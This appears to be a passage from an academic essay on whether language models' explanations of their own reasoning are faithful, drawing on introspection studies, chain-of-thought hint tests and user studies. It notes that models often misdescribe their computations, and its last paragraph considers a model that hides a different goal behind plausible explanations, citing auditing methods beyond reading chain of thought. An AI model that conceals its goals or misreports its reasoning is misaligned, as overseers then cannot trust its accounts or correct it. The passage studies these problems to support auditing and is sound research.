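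His premise about access is too strong. Within a conversation, a model can draw on more than its earlier words, because components such as induction heads carry forward internal activity from earlier in the text. Some information about the first run is therefore available, and whether the model uses it is an empirical question. Plunkett (2025) reports in *Self-Interpretability* that models could accurately state the weights they had learned to give to different attributes when making decisions. Training made their reports more accurate, and some of the improvement carried over to other decisions. The equivalent for the lender would be a language model correctly stating that it gives debt one and a half times as much weight as income. The small advantage of self-explanations in Mayne and colleagues' experiment also suggests that models use some information about their earlier processing.

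However, models often describe their computations wrongly. Anthropic found this when it compared a model's account of how it did a sum with the method it had actually used. The evidence better supports the claim that models often don't explain themselves than the claim that they cannot. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether training can help models describe their internal mechanisms as well as their outputs.

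A supporter of the functional criterion can reply that the origin of a text doesn't matter if it reliably helps people predict the model. Sarkar accepts that people rarely explain their behaviour by describing their neurons, and that their explanations work well enough for everyday purposes. He also counts LIME as a true explanation, although its formula corresponds to nothing inside the system. LIME fits its formula to the system's behaviour, whereas a language model can write an explanation without checking it against anything. But once researchers have tested a self-explanation on enough changed questions, it has been checked against the model's behaviour in a similar way.

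### Judging a text by its predictions

On a model-level account, a self-explanation is a hypothesis about the system, and the fact that the system wrote it isn't much evidence that it's true. If a model writes that it thought of a spider before answering "8", researchers can look for a representation of a spider in its internal activity, replace it with one of an ant, and see whether the answer changes. A self-explanation that passed such tests could become part of a cognitive model of the system. The hint tests also support caution about self-explanations, but they can't yet establish how faithful a given model is, because DeepSeek-R1's score can range from 39% to 95%.

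The better versions of the psychological account require that people understand the system, though the account is sometimes caricatured as approving of whatever people find satisfying. GPT-4's explanations mostly failed to meet this standard in Hong and Roth's study, where participants became much more confident but hardly more accurate. The account also predicts this kind of failure, since psychologists know that people overestimate their understanding. None of these studies built a cognitive model of the user, which might predict how much confidence an extra paragraph adds. A language model's explanation can have everything people look for in an explanation and still be wrong about the system.

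The results favour using the functional criterion to decide whether to show people self-explanations. This criterion can distinguish between uses, such as predicting answers about diabetes and predicting answers to moral dilemmas, and it counts useful information even if the text leaves out some causes. It also requires evidence from the people who will read the explanations, which so far is much weaker than the evidence from programs.

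The criterion is least helpful when a model might be hiding something. An explanation could support accurate predictions in a thousand ordinary cases and fail in the one where the model is pursuing a different goal. Developers then need evidence other than the model's own account, such as what the Jacobian lens revealed when Claude Opus 4.5 silently ignored fabricated search results. OpenAI similarly says its results with Astra underline the importance of auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's chain of thought.
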